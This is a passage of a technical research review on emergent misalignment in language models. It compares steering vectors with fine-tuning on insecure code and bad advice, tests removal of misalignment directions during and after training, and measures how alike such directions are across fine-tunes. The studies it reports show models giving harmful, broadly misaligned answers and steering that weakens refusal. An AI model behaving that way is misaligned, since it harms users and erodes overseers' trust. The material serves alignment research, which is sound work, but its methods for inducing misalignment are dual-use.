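If fine-tuning mostly shifts activations by a constant amount, adding that shift to the starting model should reproduce the fine-tuned model. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* comes close to testing this. Steering the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B with a strength of 3, at four layers a little over a third of the way through, produced coherent harmful answers to 23.32% of the 313 requests. The model fine-tuned on insecure code gave such answers to 19.81%, and the starting model to none. (The paper's sweep of strengths lists 12.78% for the same strength, so some other setting probably differed.) Steering had a larger effect than fine-tuning in all six models tested.

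The paper treats this as a warning about steering, but the results at different strengths also cast doubt on the idea that fine-tuning acts as a constant shift. At a strength of 1, which matches the average change that fine-tuning makes at each layer, the steered model gave a harmful answer to one of 313 requests. The total shift was probably larger than the one fine-tuning makes, since the vectors added at the four layers accumulate. The average shift at these layers alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the fine-tuned model's rate of nearly 20%. It might still contribute, because fine-tuning also acts at other layers and throughout the answer, and may shift activations further on harmful requests than on the programming requests used to compute the vector.

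In other models, adding the vector produces behaviour that the fine-tuned model rarely shows. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2.24% of the requests before fine-tuning on insecure code, 0.64% afterwards and 20.45% when steered. The content of the harmful answers also differs. On a 100-point scale for unrequested code, those from the fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B averaged 40.32, compared with 11.44 for the steered model. Evidently, a vector measured from a fine-tuned model can produce harmful answers without reproducing that model's behaviour.

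These rates measure compliance with harmful requests, so they are not comparable with the misalignment rates reported by Nadaf or by Drake and Eberstadt. Adding a vector that only weakened refusal would also raise compliance, and the paper cites work by Korznikov and colleagues in which random vectors made models more compliant. The paper's comparison with a vector from secure-code training helps rule out weakened refusal as the whole explanation, but a random vector of the same length would be a useful second control.

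### When one vector replaces a fine-tune

Some fine-tunes come close to adding a constant vector. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied models that learn a general fact or preference from scattered examples and then apply it elsewhere. In one task, Gemma 3 12B learned to consistently choose either the risky or the safe option, without the options being labelled as such, and then had to describe its own attitude to risk. In another, it was trained on inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless codename and had to identify the function.

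Wang and colleagues trained rank-64 LoRA corrections in the MLP of a single layer and recorded what the correction added at 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. For nearly every pair of tokens, the added vectors pointed in the same or exactly opposite directions. Adding one fixed vector extracted from these outputs also reproduced the learned behaviour, but less reliably than the LoRA correction. A single vector trained from scratch matched or beat the LoRA fine-tunes on every task except one that involved a hidden trigger, where both methods failed the final test.

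Nearly parallel outputs are weaker evidence than they appear. Activations share a large common component, so multiplying them by a fixed matrix tends to give similar outputs, however the matrix was trained. Gröger and colleagues found that even LoRA corrections with random weights moved different inputs in much the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.84 on their question-answering tasks. Their causal tests are more convincing. When the researchers replaced what a trained LoRA correction adds at each weight matrix with its average over inputs, the model kept 86% of the improvement on their nine behaviours. When they removed the average and left only the part that varies, the model kept 33% of the improvement on persona, language and format traits.

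Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to insecure code in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. They tested whether a model trained on insecure code would say that its code was insecure, but did not test for broad misalignment. The fine-tuned model said so 85% of the time. The starting model did so 76% of the time with a vector extracted from the fine-tuned model's activations, and 87% with a trained vector. With vectors from a different task, about risky financial choices, the rate on the same questions was only 18% to 22%, so the effect is specific to the task.

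Bozoukov and colleagues used a rank-1 LoRA correction in a single layer, which is a single direction by design, so their experiment tests only whether its strength needs to vary with the input. Wang and colleagues' result is more informative because their rank-64 corrections could have used many directions, but they also trained only one layer. Neither study shows that an ordinary fine-tune of every layer reduces to one vector at one layer.

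A vector that reproduces the behaviour may not be the one the fine-tune uses. On the hidden-function task, Wang and colleagues trained the vector five times with different random seeds, and the resulting vectors had low cosine similarity with one another. They also computed the obvious candidate, the activation at the function's real name minus the activation at the codename. This vector worked in early layers too, but it pointed in a very different direction from the trained ones.

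Two vectors can produce the same behaviour when added to a model's activations, even if the cosine between them is low. Suppose later layers respond only to an activation's projection onto a direction w, and two vectors of equal length each have a cosine of 0.5 with w but are otherwise random. Adding either one raises the projection by the same amount. The cosine between them is only about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because their random parts are nearly orthogonal in a high-dimensional space. If adding a vector produces the behaviour, then it has a large enough component along w, but the rest of the vector may be irrelevant.

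Adding the same vector to every prompt can also produce a behaviour that appears only in some contexts. In the hidden-trigger task, the model had to choose the risky option when a trigger was in the prompt and the safe one otherwise. A single trained vector, always added at the last token, produced this behaviour almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. Wang and colleagues traced the effect to attention, because the trigger stopped working when they restored the original model's attention queries at that token. The vector probably made the last token attend to the trigger when there was one.

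### Extracted and trained vectors

A researcher who only wants the behaviour can skip difference-in-means and train the vector directly. The model's weights stay frozen while gradient descent adjusts the vector to make the desired answers more likely. Gröger and colleagues compared one trained vector per layer with three kinds of extracted vector: difference-in-means, the first principal component of the same differences, and a vector taken from prompts containing worked examples. They chose the vector's strength using 200 instructions and tested on 800 others. The scores, averaged over 18 models, measure how well the answers fit the target behaviour on a scale from 0 to 1.

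| Behaviours | Trained vector | Best extracted vector |
|---|---|---|
| Four traits, such as a language, persona or format | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Three transformations, such as returning the last word of the input | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| Two arbitrary rules, a letter cipher and a lookup table | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| All nine | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The overall gap of 0.51 overstates how poorly difference-in-means works for behaviours like recklessness, because it includes ciphers, which nobody would expect the average difference between two sets of activations to contain. On the traits, which are closest to recklessness, the gap is 0.25. This is still large, so a better vector may exist at the same layers when an injection fails, and the failure is only weak evidence against a linear account of the trait.

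Training a vector is not a fair substitute for difference-in-means when the aim is to explain a fine-tune. A trained vector can use any route that produces the right answers. In the lookup-table case, a set of constant vectors learned arbitrary pairings that no trait direction could represent. Gröger and colleagues did find that their trained vectors partly agreed with the average push of separately trained LoRA corrections, with a cosine of 0.53 on the nine behaviours, compared with 0.07 for random LoRA weights. Difference-in-means is usually worse for control, but it is not optimised to produce the behaviour, so its success is less likely to be an artefact of optimisation.

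Adding a constant vector also does not always match full fine-tuning. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors for mathematics. The vectors came close to the performance of full fine-tuning in nearly all cases, and LoRA usually closed the remaining gap. Unlike a constant vector, LoRA can vary what it adds with the input, so the gap suggests that some of what fine-tuning learns depends on the input.

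### When the margin moves and the answers don't

Whether an injection counts as a success can depend on the measure used. A small exploratory experiment from August 2026 compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a version fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The experimenter took the mean difference between the two models' activations on medical prompts, scaled it to half the length of a typical activation, and added it to the original model at layer 15. On multiple-choice questions, the model's preference for the safe option over the unsafe one (good minus bad, the reverse of M) fell from +25.1 to −0.2. Adding a random vector of the same length left it at +19.9.

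By that measure, adding the direction eliminated the model's preference for safe advice, while the random control did not. A judge then rated free-form answers to 15 medical questions without knowing which model had written each answer.

| Model | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Original with the direction added | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Original with a random direction added | 12 | 2 | 1 |
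| Fine-tuned | 1 | 2 | 12 |

Nine of the 15 answers were still safe, and the real direction produced only one more unsafe answer than the random direction. With so few questions, one seed and one dose, that difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment can't rule out that the direction affects written answers, but it shows that a large change in the margin is poor evidence that it does.

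A margin of −0.2 is nearly even, since it makes the unsafe option only about 1.2 times as probable as the safe one. The model had lost its preference for the safe option but had not come to prefer the unsafe one. Margins between fixed free-form answers have another problem, because they compare only two of the countless answers a model could write. If the log-probability of a bad answer rises from −200 to −180, the answer becomes almost 500 million times more probable, but the model will still almost never write it.

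To show that a direction produces a trait, researchers therefore need to score the model's written answers blind and compare them with answers produced by adding a control direction at the same strength. Nadaf's 45.4% result meets most of this standard because it comes from judged answers and the random control direction had little effect.

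## Removing the direction to suppress the behaviour

Removing a direction tests whether a behaviour depends on it, while adding the direction tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. Using both tests goes back to Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found that a single direction controls refusal in chat models. The models stopped refusing when it was removed and refused harmless requests when it was added.

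Removing the direction can test whether a fine-tuned model depends on it to express the trait, and whether fine-tuning depends on it to instil the trait. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, the two tests gave different results.

### The formula

Ablation subtracts an activation's component along the unit direction u:

h′ = h − (u · h)u

Let u = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 10). The projection is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11, so the component to subtract is 11u = (6.6, 8.8), which leaves h′ = (−1.6, 1.2). The projection of h′ onto u is −0.96 + 0.96 = 0. The subtraction changes both entries of h but preserves the part perpendicular to u. To remove several perpendicular directions, the experimenter subtracts the component along each one.

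Steering with a negative strength subtracts the same multiple of the unit direction u from every activation, while ablation subtracts each activation's own component along u. If two activations have projections of 11 and 2 onto u, ablation takes both to 0. Subtracting 5u leaves projections of 6 and −3, so the second changes sign.

### Why removal at one layer may not last

Ablating the direction at one layer removes only what the model has added along it up to that point. Suppose an experimenter ablates at layer 18, and an attention head in layer 21 then uses information from earlier tokens to add 3 units along the same direction. The projection is 0 after layer 18 and 3 after layer 21. In Haseeb and Tahir's model organisms, two of the heads that contributed most to the misalignment direction were in layer 21, so ablating at layer 18 alone could miss much of what they add. Ablating only at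 a late layer can also fail, because earlier layers may already have used the direction.

Nadaf describes an experiment in which Soligo and colleagues (2025) induced misalignment with a rank-1 LoRA correction, which writes a single vector. That vector had a cosine of only 0.04 with the mean-difference direction for misalignment. Removing the direction from the correction's own output cut misalignment from 17% to 13%, so most of the effect did not depend on writing the direction there. Later layers can evidently turn a nearly perpendicular vector into misaligned behaviour.

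Ablating at every layer prevents the component from building up again. The experimenter can remove the same direction from every layer or remove each layer's own direction. Using the same direction is simpler, but it may be a poor match at some depths, since Izawa and colleagues found that persona directions can turn sharply partway through a network. Ablating at every layer also interferes with more of the computation, so it is more likely to make the answers incoherent.

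### Zero and the neutral mean

Removing the direction sets each activation's projection onto it to zero, but the projection may not be zero in a well-behaved model. Activations share a large component unrelated to the trait, and this component can also project onto the direction. If the average projection is 6 for careful answers and 9 for reckless ones, the trait accounts for a difference of 3. Setting every projection to zero moves even the careful answers by 6 on average, away from the reckless average of 9.

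The alternative is to set the projection to its average over neutral text, m:

h′ = h − (u · h)u + mu

With m = 6, this removes the difference of 3 and leaves the average careful answer where it was. It is a better test of whether the behaviour depends on the change due to the trait than setting the projection to zero, because zeroing also pushes activations towards the careful side. That push might suppress reckless answers even if the fine-tuned model produces them in some other way.

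Nadaf sets the component to zero, as do Drake and Eberstadt. Nadaf made removal the main test only after checking that the released model's activations have a sizeable component along at least one of the directions. Zero may therefore be some distance from the component's normal value in that model. The random controls do little to rule out an effect from this shift, because a random subspace of rank 4 contains on average only 4/5,120, or 0.08%, of an activation's squared length, so setting that component to zero hardly changes the activation. Replacing the component with its neutral mean would be a useful further control.

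### Removal from a finished model

Ablating the direction while the model generates its answers can reduce the behaviour without changing the fine-tuned weights. Reported reductions range from about a third to nearly 100%.

| Study | What the experimenters removed | Layers | Misaligned before | Misaligned after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soligo and colleagues | One direction, from layer 24 | All | 17% | 0.25% | 99% |
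| Nadaf | Four directions per layer | 18, 24 and 30 of 48 | 27.9% | 17.7% | 36% |
| Drake and Eberstadt | The model's own misalignment direction | Late band | 21.4% | 9.8% | 54% |
| Drake and Eberstadt | The model's own misalignment direction | All | 21.4% | 3.1% | 86% |

The figures for Soligo and colleagues are second-hand, so they deserve less weight than the others. In the other two studies, removing a random direction or subspace had no such effect. Misalignment stayed near 22% in Drake and Eberstadt's model and rose by 1.6% to 28.2% in Nadaf's. The direction therefore contributes to misaligned answers in both models, though the doubts about zero and about how well the random controls match still apply.

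Some of the spread may be due to chance. Nadaf's 95% interval for the 36% reduction runs from 17% to 52%. Drake and Eberstadt judged 800 answers in each condition, and if those answers were independent, the interval for their 54% reduction would run from about 41% to 64%. The two intervals overlap, but this doesn't show that the true effects are the same. Soligo and colleagues' 99% reduction is well above both intervals, so sampling error alone can't explain it.

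The number of layers ablated is the best-supported explanation. In Drake and Eberstadt's model, ablating at every layer increased the reduction from 54% to 86%. Some of that gain may reflect less coherent answers, but coherence would have had to fall by about two thirds to account for all of it, assuming the remaining coherent answers were misaligned as often as before. Nadaf ablated at three layers, so the model could write the component again in the layers between them and in the 17 layers after the last one.

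The choice of direction could matter just as much. According to Nadaf, Soligo and colleagues built their direction by contrasting a misaligned model with the same model before fine-tuning, and Drake and Eberstadt also used a direction from misaligned behaviour. Nadaf's subspace comes from the released model's response to descriptions of reckless and careful speakers, so it may miss changes that appear only after fine-tuning, even though it contains more directions. Drake and Eberstadt found that removing a poorly matched direction can be useless. When they ablated the direction for a model trained on insecure code, the medical model's misalignment did not go away.

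The two studies also used different questions and judges. Percentage reductions partly correct for this, since each compares a model with itself, but a reduction on Drake and Eberstadt's eight questions might not hold on a broader set. Nadaf also ablated a 14B model fine-tuned with LoRA, while Drake and Eberstadt ablated a 32B model with full fine-tuning. Testing each kind of direction at each set of layers in the same model organism would separate the most likely causes.

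None of this shows that a finished model needs the direction. Nadaf suggests that most of the misalignment may have survived because the model expresses the trait in other ways, or because ablating at three layers is too weak. In another of Nadaf's experiments, an organism built from a single steering direction gave no misaligned answers in 2,800 attempts with the subspace removed, which suggests that the ablation can be strong enough. However, Nadaf lists no rate for the same organism without the removal, so the size of the effect is unknown.

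### Removal during training

To test whether fine-tuning depends on the subspace, Nadaf removed it while training the model on risky financial advice. At every training step, a projection removed the four directions from every token's activation at layers 18, 24 and 30. The same projection acts on the gradients that pass back through those layers, so training does not push earlier layers to write along the removed directions at those points. Nadaf then switched the projection off and tested the model as an ordinary fine-tune.

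| Training condition | Misaligned answers | Reckless answers on the trained subject |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.7% | 90.2% |
| Persona subspace removed | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random subspace removed | 27.5% | 89.4% |

These rates pool three training runs per condition, with 2,100 answers each. The model trained without the subspace was fluent, with an average coherence score of 96.3 compared with 85.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. It gave no misaligned answers at any of four checkpoints, so the result does not depend on a lucky choice of checkpoint. The projection also prevented misalignment from the extreme-sports data, which otherwise produced a rate of 25.9%.

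To check whether the subspace's overlap with the assistant direction explained the result, Nadaf made the subspace perpendicular to that direction and repeated the experiment. The rate was still 0.0%, which is good evidence that the overlap was not responsible.

The random control is less thorough because it removes much less of each activation. A better control would remove an unrelated subspace that the model uses about as much. All three control runs also used the same random subspace.

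The loss of the trained behaviour is a bigger problem. Nadaf had required the model to keep giving reckless answers on its trained subject at a rate within five percentage points of the ordinary one, but it gave none. The projection may therefore have stopped the model from learning to give reckless answers at all, leaving nothing to generalise. A harmless fine-tune kept its trained behaviour under the same projection, but this does not rule out that explanation, because the judge measured both behaviours with the same alignment score. An operation that makes all answers look aligned would count as preserving the trained behaviour on harmless data and removing it on bad financial advice.

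Because the projection is switched off before testing, another possible explanation is that the model learned to give bad advice only when the component is missing, as it was during training. The bad behaviour would then still be in the weights. Generating answers with the projection on would test this.

The experiment shows that fine-tuning with these directions removed does not produce misalignment in the model's normal state. This is much stronger evidence for necessity than the 36% reduction in the finished model organism, but it concerns how the trait forms. It also doesn't show whether the subspace is needed specifically for broad misalignment or for learning to write as a reckless adviser on any subject.

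### Keeping the trained task

Drake and Eberstadt used the same kind of training-time projection on insecure code, where the trained behaviour is easier to separate from the broad behaviour. While fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B with LoRA, they removed its misalignment direction in a late band of layers on every forward pass, then tested the model without the removal. It gave misaligned answers 1.6% of the time, compared with 4.4% after training with a random direction removed and 4.75% after ordinary training.

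The model still wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the random control, so it kept much of the narrow skill. Giving risky financial advice probably requires the model to represent a reckless adviser, but writing code with a security hole may not. About a third of the broad misalignment also remained, so the result shows that the direction helps the trait form, but not that it is necessary. The experiment used only one training run per condition.

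This method closely follows concept-ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025. They find candidate directions with principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder, interpret them, and project out the unwanted ones during training. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the principal-component version reduced misalignment from training on insecure code roughly tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B.

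Whether the model keeps the intended task depends on which directions are removed. Nadaf reports that when Casademunt and colleagues removed the leading principal components without interpreting them first, the misalignment disappeared but so did the intended task. Their candidate directions also come from a comparison with a completed misaligned fine-tune, so a developer must first train the misaligned model they want to avoid. Adding 100 harmless examples to the training data worked as well, so projecting out directions is most useful to someone who cannot change the data. The projection results support a role for the selected directions but do not show that any one of them is necessary.

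### Why steering away can backfire

Drake and Eberstadt found that subtracting the misalignment direction during training can increase misalignment. They fully fine-tuned a 7B model on bad medical advice while steering its activations away from the direction. Over three training runs, misalignment averaged 24.2% without steering and 49.7% with it. In one run, doubling the steering strength raised the rate from 37.8% to 51.2%. Steering along random directions gave 15.5% to 19.4%, so the increase is not a general effect of disturbing the activations.

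Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that training compensates for the steering. Suppose the starting model has a projection of 1 onto the direction, and fitting the bad answers requires a projection of 5. If the experimenter subtracts 3 at every step, training must make the weights add 7 instead of 4. The weights still add the extra 3 after the steering stops.

| Intervention during training | What the weights learn to add | Projection after it stops |
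|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 |
| Subtract 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Add 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Set the projection to 0 | 0 | 1 |

Adding the direction can therefore protect a model, because it supplies part of the change that the weights would otherwise learn. Drake and Eberstadt cite Chen and colleagues' 2025 work on persona vectors for this method, called preventative steering. Ablation instead uses a projection to reset whatever the weights write along the direction to zero, so writing more cannot improve the fit and training has nothing to compensate for.

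The toy model assumes that the bad answers require a particular projection, but a real model could fit them in other ways. Measuring the finished models' projections with the steering off would test whether they overshoot. The account also doesn't explain why random steering reduced misalignment below the unsteered rate in every run.

Nadaf contrasts this increase with the reduction from 21.4% to 9.8% and concludes that the operation explains the difference, since both experiments used bad medical advice and full fine-tuning. But Drake and Eberstadt obtained the reduction by ablating the direction in a 32B model after training, and the increase by steering a 7B model during training, so timing and model size also differed. A direct comparison would require projecting the direction out of the 7B model while training it on the same medical data.

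Drake and Eberstadt take the increase as a warning that removing the direction is not a general remedy. The increase is a good reason to be wary of steering away from the direction during training, but they did not test removal in that setting. Nadaf's successful projections used openly bad financial and sports advice, though with LoRA. The increase shows that the misalignment direction affects what training produces, but it is little evidence of whether the direction is necessary, because the direction was never removed from the model.

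### Penalties and longer training

A projection removes a component completely. A softer method penalises it in the training loss, so the model can still use the component if it helps enough with the task. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, applied such a penalty to a small set of sparse-autoencoder features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They looked for features that changed when the model became misaligned, then kept those that could both cause misalignment in the starting model and reduce it in the misaligned one.

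For a feature that misalignment strengthens, let z be its strength in the model under training and z₀ its strength in a frozen copy of the starting model on the same text. The penalty is

P = average over answer tokens of max(0, z − z₀)²

with one such term for each selected feature. For features that misalignment weakens, the subtraction runs the other way. The training loss becomes the ordinary loss plus λP, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a feature has a strength of 2 in the starting model, the penalty is 0 at any strength up to 2 and 9 at a strength of 5. The starting model's own use of the feature costs nothing, so the method avoids the problem of treating zero as neutral.

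Ustaomeroglu and Qu used features found with financial data when fine-tuning models on six kinds of harmful data. At λ = 13,000, emergent misalignment fell by 93% on average. Incoherent answers became 2.72 percentage points more common, and performance on the trained task, usually giving bad advice on one subject, fell by 4.14%. This is better evidence than Nadaf's that training can suppress broad misalignment while keeping the narrow behaviour, although the two studies used different models and interventions.

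Misalignment returned under prolonged training, even with the penalty in place. Ustaomeroglu and Qu report evidence consistent with the model using other features or layers. Chen and colleagues had a similar problem. According to Nadaf, when they penalised changes in the projection onto a trait direction, the model learned to represent the trait along other directions.

If misalignment returns through other features, the penalised features often produce the trait but aren't necessary for it. This is harder to conclude with a soft penalty, because it allows small increases in the penalised features, and many small increases might add up. To rule that out, an experimenter could measure the penalised features after misalignment returns and then ablate them.

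Nadaf's complete projection suppressed misalignment better over the period tested. After two passes through the data, the model gave misaligned answers 0.024% of the time, compared with 25.3% after ordinary training of the same length. Two passes may be too few for the model to learn misalignment another way, so the result doesn't show that a projection prevents misalignment indefinitely.

### Gradients and weights

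The experiments so far change activations. Nadaf also tried to stop the weights from learning to write along the persona subspace. In a LoRA correction BA, the columns of B are the vectors that the correction can write. If G is the gradient for B and the columns of Q are the perpendicular directions to avoid, the filtered gradient is

G′ = G − QQᵀG

The filter removes the forbidden part of each gradient before the optimiser updates B. Nadaf trained only the attention output and MLP output matrices, the two kinds that write into the residual stream. Misalignment was 26.6% with the filter and 26.7% without it. The model also kept its trained behaviour, at a rate of 81.9% with the filter and 80.1% without it.

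The likely explanation is that the filter only stops the LoRA corrections from writing directly along the subspace. The weights can still learn to write other vectors that later layers turn into the persona direction, as in Soligo and colleagues' rank-1 correction. Projecting the activations, by contrast, removes the component at the chosen layers whatever produced it. The two experiments trained different sets of matrices, so their rates are not directly comparable, but each had its own control. The filter result shows that misalignment can form without direct writing, but the model may still need the subspace in its activations.

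Keeping only the part of the gradient inside the subspace reduced misalignment to 11.5% and reckless answers on the trained subject to 50.7%. Training confined to these directions can therefore produce some misalignment, but less than ordinary training does, and the model learns the narrow task less well.

Nadaf then blocked eight directions taken from the weight changes of three published model organisms. These directions contained 17.1% of the squared size of an ordinary fine-tune's B matrices, over a hundred times the 0.16% expected by chance. Blocking them lowered the log-probability margin for misaligned answers by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for random directions, and the rate of answers judged misaligned fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. With questions as the unit of analysis, the fall in the margin has a p-value of 0.052. Blocking had a much larger effect on prompts that asked the model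 to write as a bad character, where the margin for doing so over refusing fell from 9.31 to 3.50. The directions matter to some extent, but the small effect on misaligned answers is not evidence that misalignment depends on them.

Editing the weights after training was no more successful. Nadaf tried three edits, all based on removing directions from what the attention and MLP output matrices write:

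- The first edit targeted a direction for being a misaligned assistant, after subtracting the part shared with merely portraying a villain. Removing it from the released model lowered the margin for portraying bad characters by 0.46 and the margin for misaligned answers by only 0.23, so it did not isolate the harmful trait.
- Another removed the persona subspace from the published organisms' LoRA corrections. That component made up only about 0.3% of the weight change, and taking it out did not reduce misalignment more than the trained behaviour in any of the three organisms.
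- The last edit removed the subspace from six output matrices in the released model. Nadaf then injected the persona direction to see whether misalignment had become harder to produce. It appeared at the same dose as before, 15% of the typical activation length.

The injection test is a weak test of the edit because it adds the direction straight to the residual stream, bypassing the edited matrices, and the later layers that respond to the direction are unchanged. Even an edit that stopped the model from writing the direction on its own would probably fail. Extracting the persona subspace again from the edited model was more informative. Nadaf found that about 97% of the new subspace lay inside the one the edit was meant to clear, because layers outside the six matrices can still write there.

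Nadaf tested only the edit to the LoRA corrections on models that were already misaligned, and measured all three edits with log-probability margins instead of written answers. The results are good evidence that these edits don't remove the trait, but other weight edits might. They also provide little evidence that the trait can occur without the direction, because the edits did not keep the direction out of the activations.

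## Comparing directions across fine-tunes

If training on bad medical advice and training on risky financial advice move a model along the same direction, a developer could find that direction once and use it to monitor models trained on other harmful data. If each dataset has its own direction, the developer has to find a new one for every fine-tune. Researchers usually test this by measuring the cosine similarity between directions from different fine-tunes. Several have found high values, but two fine-tunes can also have similar directions for reasons unrelated to the harmful behaviour.

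### Making the directions comparable

The cosine between directions from two models is meaningful only if both models use the same axes. Fine-tunes of the same starting model roughly share axes because fine-tuning adjusts an existing network. If the two models were each trained from scratch, entry 700 of an activation in one has no particular relation to entry 700 in the other. The directions should also come from the same layer and token positions.

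A researcher can compare the models' difference-in-means directions, each computed from bad and good answers, to see whether the models distinguish such answers in similar ways. The researcher can also compare the models' shifts to see whether training changed their activations in similar ways. A model's shift is its average activation minus the starting model's on the same text.

Sampling error lowers the cosine. If two estimated directions have cosines of c₁ and c₂ with their true directions, and their errors are independent, then

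measured cosine ≈ c₁ × c₂ × true cosine

In the earlier example with 50 answers per class, each estimate had a cosine of 0.71 with the true direction. If two fine-tunes had the same true direction, the measured cosine between them would be only 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.50. Researchers can correct for this by estimating c₁ and c₂ from split halves of the data.

Training the same model again on the same data also gives a slightly different direction. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated their LoRA fine-tune on insecure code with different random seeds, the directions had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 with one another. Each direction had a split-half reliability of about 0.98, so sampling error was not the cause. A cosine of 0.8 between directions from fine-tunes on different data can therefore be about as high as the method allows.

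### How unrelated fine-tunes can look alike

The cosine between two directions rises if the bad answers in both datasets differ from the good ones in the same stylistic way. Suppose medical recklessness shifts activations by 2 along the first axis and financial recklessness shifts them by 2 along the second. If the bad answers in both datasets are also more casual than the good ones, and this adds 1.8 along a third axis, the two directions are (2, 0, 1.8) and (0, 2, 1.8). Their cosine is 3.24/7.24 = 0.45, even though the shifts from recklessness alone are orthogonal.

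Using the same answer pairs for every model can have a larger effect, because each fine-tune inherits the starting model's distinction between harmful and sound advice. If the inherited part has length 3 and two fine-tunes each add a part of length 1, perpendicular to the inherited part and to each other, the cosine between their differences in means is 9/10 = 0.90. To remove the inherited part, the researcher can subtract the starting model's difference on the same pairs from each fine-tune's difference and compare what remains.

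Comparing shifts avoids this problem but introduces another, because some of the change may be common to all fine-tuning. For example, Drake and Eberstadt's fine-tunes of a 32B chat model all moved it back towards its state before chat training. The shifts had cosines of −0.75 to −0.80 with the direction of chat training, whatever the code data or method. Two shifts that each have a cosine of −0.78 with that direction would have a cosine of about 0.61 with each other, even if they were otherwise unrelated. All these models were trained on plain text without chat formatting, which may explain some of the common movement.

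### Evidence for a shared direction

In the best-known comparison, Soligo and colleagues (2025) studied model organisms fine-tuned on different narrow datasets. According to Nadaf, the cosines between their mean-difference directions were above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing one organism's direction from two others, which had different training data and LoRA set-ups, also eliminated 90% and 78% of their misalignment. This transfer is stronger evidence than the cosines, because removing a direction that represented only a shared style would probably not have reduced misalignment so much. However, all the organisms were LoRA fine-tunes of one released model, so the result shows only that different datasets can produce similar directions when fine-tuning starts from the same model.

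Nadaf measured how similar the shifts of the medical, financial and sports organisms were, after removing the component that any two shifts would share. The similarity index averaged 0.90 across 24 layers, ranging from 0.84 to 0.94. Random vectors would score 0.014 by chance, but this baseline is too low because the network turns arbitrary weight changes into partly similar activation changes.

The better null, mentioned earlier, runs the same comparison on random LoRA corrections matched in size to the real ones. Nadaf's random corrections scored 0.16 before removing the common component and 0.11 afterwards. The real organisms scored 0.90 both times. Their similarity therefore doesn't come from the network's response to arbitrary weight changes, or from the component that the procedure removed. (An appendix describes the null differently, as a reshuffling of the shifts, so it is not entirely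 clear how the 0.11 arose.)

However, fine-tuning on any conversational advice might move a model towards confident answers of a certain length, and the random corrections would not reproduce that because they were not trained. Three harmless fine-tunes, on sound medical, financial and sports advice, would be a stricter control. If they also scored 0.90 with the misaligned organisms, the shared shift would have little to do with misalignment. The 24 layers also add less certainty than 24 independent measurements would, because each layer's activation contains the output of the layers below it and the comparison involves only three organisms.

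Nadaf also tested whether the fine-tunes shared behaviour. Training on risky financial advice raised the log-probability margin on medical questions by 51, and training on bad medical advice raised it on financial questions by 11. These figures cover only one pair of subjects. Harmless training can also make bad answers more probable, so without a harmless fine-tune for comparison, the figures are weak evidence of a shared trait.

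In another experiment, Nadaf spread a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects to test whether training on them together strengthened the effect. The log-probability of bad answers rose by 12.6 more than it did with four LoRA corrections trained separately, one per subject, and added together. But on the full margin, which also counts the good answers, the difference was −9.2. The judged rate of misaligned answers was not reliably higher than the average for single subjects. Joint training may have some extra effect, but these results are weak evidence that it works through one shared direction.

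The attention heads that Haseeb and Tahir's organisms had in common are further evidence of a shared mechanism, although those organisms also came from one starting model. Overall, the evidence for a shared direction is good for LoRA organisms trained on bad advice in conversational form, but weaker for other kinds of data and other training methods.

### Why the scale of the axes matters

Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a few high-variance directions can dominate the cosine between two difference vectors. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 99/101 ≈ 0.98. If activations have a standard deviation of 10 along the first axis and 1 along the second, dividing each entry by its axis's standard deviation gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0.

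This rescaling is called whitening. For difference vectors a and b, and the activations' covariance matrix Σ, the whitened cosine is

aᵀΣ⁻¹b / √(aᵀΣ⁻¹a × bᵀΣ⁻¹b)

Drake and Eberstadt used whitened cosines to compare misalignment directions from four 32B fine-tunes. Three were full fine-tunes. The fourth, on insecure code, used LoRA because full fine-tuning on that data produced too little misalignment to estimate a direction.

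| Pair of training sets | Whitened cosine |
|---|---|
| Code and medical | 0.27 |
| Medical and financial | 0.12 |
| Code and sports | 0.11 |
| Medical and sports | 0.10 |
| Financial and sports | 0.04 |
| Code and financial | 0.03 |

All six cosines were higher than those for a direction unrelated to misalignment, but far below the 0.75 to 0.84 between repeated runs on code. Without whitening, the cosine between the financial and sports directions was 0.57 instead of 0.04. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the datasets have largely separate directions, except for a substantial overlap between code and medical advice. That overlap ranged from 0.18 to 0.30 when they re-estimated the code direction from other training runs.

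Whitening does not necessarily make the comparison more accurate, because it gives more weight to directions in which activations barely vary, and later layers may not respond to those directions. Steering and ablation also act on the original activations, so the ordinary cosine may better predict whether an intervention will transfer. Testing transfer directly avoids choosing a scale, but the results conflict. Soligo and colleagues' direction worked in models trained on other data, whereas removing the code direction from Drake and Eberstadt's medical model left its misalignment in place.

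The two studies differ in model size, training method and datasets, and any of these could explain the conflict. Even without whitening, the financial–sports cosine is 0.57 in the 32B full fine-tunes, well below the 0.90 for Nadaf's 14B LoRA organisms, although one figure compares difference-in-means directions and the other compares shifts. Computing both measures on the same fine-tunes, with and without whitening, would show how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from how the directions were measured.

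### Was the direction there before fine-tuning?

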